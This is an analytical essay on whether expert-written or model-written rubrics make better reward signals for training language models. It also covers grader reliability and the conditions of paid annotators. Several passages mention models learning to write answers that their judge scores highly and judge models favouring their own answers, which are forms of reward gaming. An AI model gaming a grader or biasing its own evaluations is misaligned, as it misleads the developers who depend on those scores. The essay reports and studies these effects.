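Giving the rubric-writing model a reference answer added 3.9 points, so the expert's knowledge of what a good answer contains helped. Having physicians write the criteria themselves added nothing further. The model's 1.1-point lead over the physicians is probably chance, since what appears to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another. But the test should have favoured the physicians, because their training rubrics came from the same collection as the criteria used for grading. Scale AI also sells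 expert data, so it had no commercial reason to look for this result.

The model trained to imitate expert answers scored worst, although similar answers were useful as a basis for rubrics. The rubric-trained models instead made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored each attempt. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so some of these models' advantage over imitation may have come from learning to write answers that it scores highly.

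The experiment used one small model in one field, so it can't show how much expert-written criteria matter for frontier models. A model that scores around 35% still has many basic things to learn, and almost any sensible checklist will include them. A frontier model probably meets those criteria already, so its attempts would differ only on points that a less careful author might leave out, such as Anna's deadline. Having experts write the criteria could therefore matter much more for that model.

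How much the reference answers helped also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. In a further comparison without reference answers, rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini led to a score of 32.4%, while those written by GPT-4o led to 34.2%, close to the physicians' result. Both models are now old, and a current one might have enough medical knowledge to do without the reference answers on many questions, though it would still need them where that knowledge is wrong.

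### Rubrics with no expert involved

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, removed the expert's answer too. Their method works like this:

1. The model in training makes eight attempts at a question.
2. A saved copy of the original model reads all eight and writes a single answer that reconciles them.
3. The same copy turns that answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria.
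4. GPT-4o marks each attempt, and the reward is the share of criteria it meets.

They tested this on HealthBench with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For two of the models, training with these self-written rubrics produced results similar to training with the physicians' rubrics. For all three, the self-written rubrics worked better than asking GPT-4o directly whether an attempt matched the combined answer. The full method improved scores by up to 30% relative to the starting model.

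Combining attempts helps because one may include a warning that another leaves out. It can occasionally correct a mistake common to all of them, as it did on about 1% of a set of mathematics problems, where the combined answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. Still, if none of a model's eight replies to Anna mentions August 2027, the combined reply probably won't either, and the rubric will give no credit for the deadline. The method also stops helping once the attempts become too similar, because little is left to reconcile.

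Larger models can write much more demanding rubrics. For *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several frontier models propose criteria for about 110,000 questions and merged the proposals. A model then compared two excellent answers to each question and added criteria for whatever made an answer exceptional. Medical questions averaged more than 30 criteria, compared with 7.5 in the original Scale AI dataset.

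Li and colleagues then rewrote the rubrics for Scale AI's medical questions with this method and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each version. The model trained with the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and the one trained with the new rubrics scored 62.1. That 14-point gap is far larger than any difference between human-written and model-written rubrics in Scale AI's experiment. But the new rubrics came from stronger models and were longer and harder, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

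### What models leave out

Other evidence is much less favourable to model-written criteria. In one test described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics tended to cover superficial features such as format and length, and often omitted unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible or safe. Longer reasoning by the models didn't close the gap. In another experiment in the survey, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

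These results don't necessarily contradict Scale AI's. The 27% figure comes from pairs chosen because they are hard to judge, where a missing criterion is most likely to change the verdict. An imperfect rubric can more easily reward the right attempts on ordinary medical questions. *RubricRAG*'s (2026) findings on HealthBench fit this explanation: models captured the general intent of the physicians' rubrics but missed detailed criteria based on clinical knowledge. Yet Scale AI's model-written rubrics trained a small model just as well as the physicians' did, so a rubric can differ from an expert's and still be good enough to learn from.

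In experiments on creative and practical writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) found that adding model-written rubrics to ordinary training on examples helped when the model first discovered criteria and then consolidated them, but not when it generated the rubrics in a single step.

A model can also copy nonsense from a question into the rubric it writes. One chemistry question in Scale AI's dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so a model trained on the question could earn them by making up an explanation. A chemist would probably have corrected or discarded the question.

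Experts should have their clearest advantage in anticipating mistakes, which is part of Foody's case for hiring them. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that the model's pitfalls were too vague to penalise the mistakes that matter, and that writing good ones requires human intuition and expertise. They didn't test pitfalls written by physicians, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

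A lab can also have a model write the first draft and pay an expert to revise it. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, compared rubrics from three frontier models with a version that people had revised. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, and the reviewers seem mainly to have tightened criteria that were vague or too easy to meet. GPT-5.1's drafts were the closest to the revised version. Revising probably takes far less time than writing from scratch, but a reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may not notice what it omits.

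### Stretching a hundred expert judgements

Experts can contribute examples and explanations instead of writing separate criteria for every task. In October 2026, researchers at the investment company Vanguard tried this on a model that rewrites questions to help a search system find better documents (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning and any important names. A judge model then applied these criteria to every attempt during training.

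The point was to give GRPO more reward differences to learn from. The table shows how often the rewards differed within a group of eight, and how often the trained model's search found the answer in its first three results.

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in the first three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting or training | – | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
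| Graded search results and the experts' rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase from 6.5% to 44.6% came from grading the search results more finely, which a program can do without experts. But that alone just brought the model back to the level of the original questions. Adding the rubric improved the results by two points, and changing its weight in the reward made little difference.

This is an encouraging result from 100 graded examples, but it doesn't show that the examples had to come from experts. The test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones, and a language model could easily have suggested the same four criteria. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare their rubric with a model-written one, which would have been the most useful test for a lab deciding whether to pay for a rubric like theirs.

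### How closely automatic graders agree with professionals

Even a perfect rubric needs a judge that applies it correctly. HealthBench's original judge was GPT-4.1. To check such judges, OpenAI had two to five physicians assess whether an answer met a criterion in each of 29,511 cases. The choice of judge can change a model's score. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, regraded an OpenAI model on one part of HealthBench with Google's Gemma 4 31B and got a score 6.4 points below OpenAI's. Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on criteria shared by many conversations and more lenient on those written for a single one, so no fixed correction would make the scores comparable.

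This makes one of RubricHub's most striking results hard to interpret. Its 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's 67.2, but GPT-5's score came from OpenAI's own report. Even if the lead is real, it reflects intensive training on medical rubrics more than general ability, since the model scored 58.5% on a test of graduate-level science where GPT-5 scored 85.7%.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a test of office work from 44 occupations. OpenAI recruited people with at least four years in their occupation, and an average of 14, to write the tasks. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks. Those who did wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through an average of five human reviews.

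For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals compared finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. They didn't need a rubric, but each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choices. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the professionals themselves.

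The five-point gap in agreement understates the difference in accuracy between the grader and a professional. If there were no ties and everyone's errors were independent, 71% agreement between professionals would mean that each was right about 82% of the time, and 66% agreement with them would mean that the grader was right about 75% of the time. The grader would therefore make roughly 40% more mistakes than a professional, though a lab could run it thousands of times for the price of one expert comparison. The grader also agreed less with people when it judged work from OpenAI's more capable models.

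Comparing whole answers may capture something that a rubric misses. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites JudgmentBench, which tested how well rubrics and direct comparisons recovered a known quality ranking of legal work. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, rubrics scored 0.150 and direct comparisons 0.908. Edwin Chen's objection to grading a poem with a checklist may also apply to legal writing, even though checklists might seem well suited to it. If the best legal advice isn't the advice that meets the most criteria, rewarding a model for meeting every criterion is of little use.

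### When similar models write, mark and test

If a similar model applies a model-written rubric and then judges the result, it may miss mistakes from earlier stages because it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the rubric.

Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 models on criteria that a program can check, so they knew when a judge was wrong. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. Such errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right on 97% of criteria overall. Most of the bias remained when the researchers compared answers that were similarly hard to judge.

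On HealthBench, where no program can determine the right verdict, each judge was compared with a panel of five models. GPT-5 favored its own answers by about four points, and one small Gemma model favored its own by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no clear preference for their own answers. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe mistakes, and for subjects such as communication and when to send someone to an emergency department. Having several judges vote reduced the bias on criteria that a program can check, but didn't eliminate it.

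Few training studies are completely circular, because most use human criteria or some other outside check at the end.

| Study | Author of the training criteria | Judge during training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Physicians or an OpenAI model | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' criteria, marked by GPT-4o-mini |
| Jayalath and colleagues | A copy of the model being trained | GPT-4o | Physicians' criteria, marked by GPT-4o |
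| Bansal and colleagues | Researchers, using experts' explanations | A fixed language model | Search results, and judges from other model families |

Having physicians write the criteria, as in the first two studies, protects against a rubric that rewards the wrong things, but not against a judge that misapplies it. If GPT-4o-mini gives credit for a vague warning where a physician wanted a specific one, a model can learn during training to write vague warnings and then earn points for them in the test too. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between human and model authors, since the same judge scored both versions. At Vanguard, judges from other model families also rated the results of training with the experts' rubric higher, but the average score rose only from 0.743 to 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

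Yu and colleagues reduce the judge's role by using a program to check each criterion where possible. For Anna's question, a language model would extract the month from a reply, and a program would compare it with August 2027. The language model would not be shown the right answer, because a model that can see it may report it even when the reply never gives it. A judge would still decide whether the warning is clear. In tests on questions about images, this method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than rewarding only the final answer, and fewer failed attempts wrongly received credit. The program can catch a reply with the wrong month, but a tax attorney would still have to check the answer key.

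## Whether hiring experts is enough to get good data

A lab could pay a tax attorney to check the answer key to Anna's question and still end up with the wrong date, August 2026. She might have only four minutes for it, or think her job is to check the wording, or paste the question into a chatbot and copy the reply. Her licence shows that she can catch the mistake, but whether she does also depends on how the company instructs, pays and checks her.

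People who build training tasks seem to find managing experts harder than recruiting them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, "but managing them and doing quality control is hard". Founders who sell quality control have some reason to stress its difficulty. But a researcher at a young AI lab also said it's hard to find people to oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't just using language models.

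### What an interview can establish

According to Contrary Research, every applicant to Mercor has a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reads the applicant's résumé and asks follow-up questions. Applicants can retake the interview up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise on judging AI answers with rubrics.

Retakes are fair to a good lawyer who had a bad day, but they also help unqualified applicants get in. An unqualified applicant with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, if the attempts are independent. The written exercise is probably a better test because it resembles the job.

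An expert may still lack skills needed to produce good training data. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huxiu that an engineer who writes good Python is no longer enough, because the training data must also show how the engineer connects different tools inside a customer-management system. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted task builders who know their field, write expert-level prompts and understand how people use AI products. One thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, might be better than an AI researcher at finding what models can't yet do.

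### What professionals say about the work

*The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. Most used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Katya, a former journalist and content marketer, joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. Managers called the customer "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. Katya liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced it was cancelled.

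On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone rushed to do as many as possible before they ran out. A later project was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to write questions the model couldn't answer, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said projects became more demanding as they went on, while time limits got shorter and pay fell. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up and brought in new recruits.

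Chris, a television writer, worked under monitoring software called Insightful, which timed him to the second. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it displayed a prompt asking whether he was working. The company could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris was afraid of exceeding the time limits, so he worked unpaid with the software switched off while he read the instructions and whenever he ran over. The company says it needs the software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI.

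The blog Almost Social (2026) quotes a passage in which workers learn in the evening that new tasks are coming, ask whether they will be able to sleep, and then swap tips for staying awake. According to an excerpt on Longreads, people with the right expertise who work fast and get lucky can make decent money. Thirty interviews can't show how common the bad experiences are among the roughly 30,000 professionals who Mercor says work on its platform each week.

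### What these conditions could do to the data

Dzieza documents the working conditions but doesn't measure their effect on the data. The time limits seem most likely to harm it. A retail specialist told him that her limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. With less than half the original time, an expert will probably still write the obvious criteria, but she is more likely to leave out the unusual mistakes that only an expert would think of, which are the reason for hiring her.

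Unpaid work can also mislead the people who set time limits. If a task takes Chris eight hours and he records six, his manager has evidence that six hours is enough. Anyone who refuses to work for free then has to save time, perhaps by skimming the instructions.

When workers take tasks from a shared pool as fast as they can finish them, the fast workers have more influence over the data. Suppose one person needs 10 minutes per task and gets 80% right, while another needs 20 minutes and gets 95% right. If they split the tasks evenly, 87.5% of the results will be correct. If they share a pool, the faster worker does two-thirds of the tasks and the figure drops to 85%. The loss is small, but if the company then removes the slower worker, the figure falls to 80%.

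Secrecy about the client is easier to defend, because labs want to keep their training priorities from competitors. But a rubric for Anna's question should probably depend on whether the model will advise tax professionals or homeowners. The instructions could specify the intended users without naming the lab.

The labs may cause some of the instability. Huxiu reports that their orders often reach Mercor and its competitors with little warning, so switching suppliers might not give workers steadier projects.

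The data may still be good. Other workers review it before delivery, and Mercor's own run on GLM 4.7 suggests that models can learn a lot from its tasks. A direct test would give similar experts either eight hours or three and a half for the same tasks, then train a copy of one model on each set of data. Without such a test, it is plausible but unproven that these conditions lower quality.

### Experts who ask a chatbot

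The retail specialist's job was to write questions that models couldn't answer. When her limit reached three and a half hours, she switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, had it rewrite the text to sound more human.

Data companies strictly forbid AI-generated submissions, and their employees told Dzieza that filtering them out is a constant struggle. Model-written material can be excellent training data, so the usual explanation for the ban, that models get worse when they train on AI output, is too simple. Du and colleagues' model, for example, learned more from a reasoning model's solutions than from those of former maths competitors.

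A better reason for the ban is that the lab is paying for a source of knowledge independent of the models. If a contractor has ChatGPT draft a rubric, the rubric is likely to omit whatever ChatGPT overlooks, and the lab could have generated the rubric itself for almost nothing. Hidden use also undermines blind solving, which depends on people reaching their answers independently. If two solvers copy the same answer from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the answer they agree on is still right only 70% of the time.

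The specialist's shortcut may have done little harm, since asking a chatbot to attempt a question is a sensible way to find out whether it's hard. The shortcut would matter more if she had also let the chatbot write the answer and the criteria.

### Expert prices for students' work

Sometimes no expert does the work. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a late-November article that relies heavily on anonymous sources and other outlets' reporting, describes a Beijing model developer's order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming, with a budget of 50 yuan (about $7) for each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan. The next contractor kept about half of that and split the work among campus agents and organisers of part-time workers. The students who did the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per task, or 3% to 6% of the original price. Mercor, by comparison,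 pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue.

Buyers usually checked only 3% to 5% of the items, so the contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This works only if the buyer checks the beginning of the delivery. If the buyer picked ten items at random, the chance that all ten came from the careful part would be about one in ten trillion. A few random checks by someone who knows law or medicine would have exposed the fraud.

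Other suppliers reportedly sell model output as expert work. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), some run leading reasoning models through large numbers of accounts, reformat the output and sell it as advanced reasoning data. The article cites Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, who says that a few leading companies do hire experts, but many small startups sell almost entirely synthetic data that someone may have glanced at. Huxiu's earlier article also mentions reports of synthetic data sold with an expert's endorsement. In such cases, the expert's credentials may be real even if the expert did little or none of the work.

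Buyers are responding with ablations and blacklists, but judging a supplier is still hard. People in the industry told 虎嗅网 that one lab may find a batch useful after training on it while another finds the same batch useless. This could mean that the labs test badly, or that one model had already learned what the data covers. Several people said that contacts at the labs matter most in winning orders. Some suppliers have reportedly promised shares or a cut of the profits to people who influence purchases. These accounts concern China's data market and aren't evidence that Mercor or Surge AI does the same.

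A lab also needs competent people of its own. An unnamed insider attributes the high standard of ByteDance's video data to senior staff who worked on it themselves. The same person says nobody wanted to lead a similar effort for language models, because the company's internal rewards didn't encourage it. This is one person's opinion, but it's a reasonable warning to any lab that buys data and then pays no attention to it.

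### Relying on a few suppliers

In March 2026, attackers breached Mercor through software or a service it relied on, which is known as a supply-chain attack. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked and that the leak led to class-action lawsuits. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information and Wired.

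A company that supplies several labs is an attractive target, since it may hold unreleased tasks, answer keys and grading criteria for all of them. A leak could reveal a lab's plans to its rivals and spoil any tasks meant for testing. A lab that suspends work with the supplier has to find another, whose workers then have to learn the lab's standards.

A lab that uses several suppliers can cope better when one is interrupted, but its data can leak from more places. If each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, a lab with three suppliers has about a 14% chance of at least one.

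Data quality also depends on how suppliers divide the money labs pay them. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56% by 2030. Contractors' pay and other direct costs would then fall from 67 cents of each dollar of revenue to 44. The expected rise is attributed to growth and a different mix of business. Mercor could achieve it by selling the same environment to several customers, but also by paying experts less or reviewing their work less carefully, and a lab might not notice those cuts until the data got worse.

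### What annotators learn on the job

If much of the skill comes from doing the work, a lab might be able to train people without credentials. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether annotators improve with practice. In the study, 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at teenagers. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and the other fifteen were teenagers, parents and teachers. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. Across all annotators, this produced two sets of labels for the same 150 dialogues.

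| Measure | Experts, first and second time | Non-experts, first and second time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the group (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.383, 0.405 | 0.290, 0.286 |
| Techniques found per dialogue | 2.06, 2.29 | 2.68, 2.51 |
| Possible consequences listed per dialogue | 2.28, 3.27 | 2.45, 2.51 |

Annotators also became about 11% faster and more certain of their answers. The non-experts became more certain too, although they agreed with each other no more than before, so an annotator's growing confidence isn't proof of skill.

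The researchers then gave a language model examples from either the first or the second set and tested it on the dialogues labelled in between. They scored it by dividing the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators named by the number that either named. For example, if the model names flattery and guilt and the annotators name flattery and fear, the score is one third. With 30 examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using the earlier labels and 0.536 using the later ones. A small Llama model trained on all the examples improved only from 0.268 to 0.275.

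These gains appeared when at least three of the five annotators had to agree on a technique, but were negligible when only two had to agree. The same annotators also produced the test labels, after a session in which the researchers answered their questions about the first round. The later labels may therefore have matched the test better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, whether or not those habits made the labels more accurate.

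The study is better evidence for keeping experts on a project than for replacing them, because the experts seem to have improved the most. Replacing annotators every few weeks would waste whatever they had learned. Besiroglu and colleagues want full-time specialists partly for similar reasons. 虎嗅网 reports that the data company Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full time.

Other research suggests that generalists can also produce good data. Markiewicz and colleagues cite a study in which language learners contributed high-quality labels as their skills improved. In its summarisation project, OpenAI also got good results from raters it supervised closely but hadn't chosen for professional knowledge.

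### When a trained generalist could do the job

A generalist is most likely to succeed when an expert can write the rules down, her mistakes show up soon enough to correct her, and there is enough similar work to justify the cost of training. Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour and a generalist costs $45, the lowest rate in the job advert that led Katya to Mercor. If training takes 40 hours of the generalist's time and 10 hours of the expert's, it costs $3,300.

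| How the generalist works after training | Saving per hour of expert work replaced | Hours she must work to repay the training |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the expert | $105 | 31 |
| Half as fast | $60 | 110 |
| Half as fast, with 12 minutes of expert review for each hour of expert work replaced | $30 | 220 |

In the last case, which seems the most realistic for difficult work, she would need about five and a half weeks of full-time work at the expert's quality. Katya's first project ended two days after she joined, which is too soon even in the best case. A lab that keeps changing its orders may therefore have to hire people who already know the subject, even for work that a generalist could have learned.

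Anna's question is a good candidate for training. An attorney could explain the residence rule in a few minutes, and a careful generalist could then check hundreds of replies for the right deadline. But if the next homeowner were an army officer posted away from home, the generalist might mark August 2027 as correct again, because nobody had told her that some members of the armed forces can get more time. An attorney would be more likely to ask about the posting. A lab that uses generalists therefore still needs an attorney to write the rules and decide which cases the rules don't cover.
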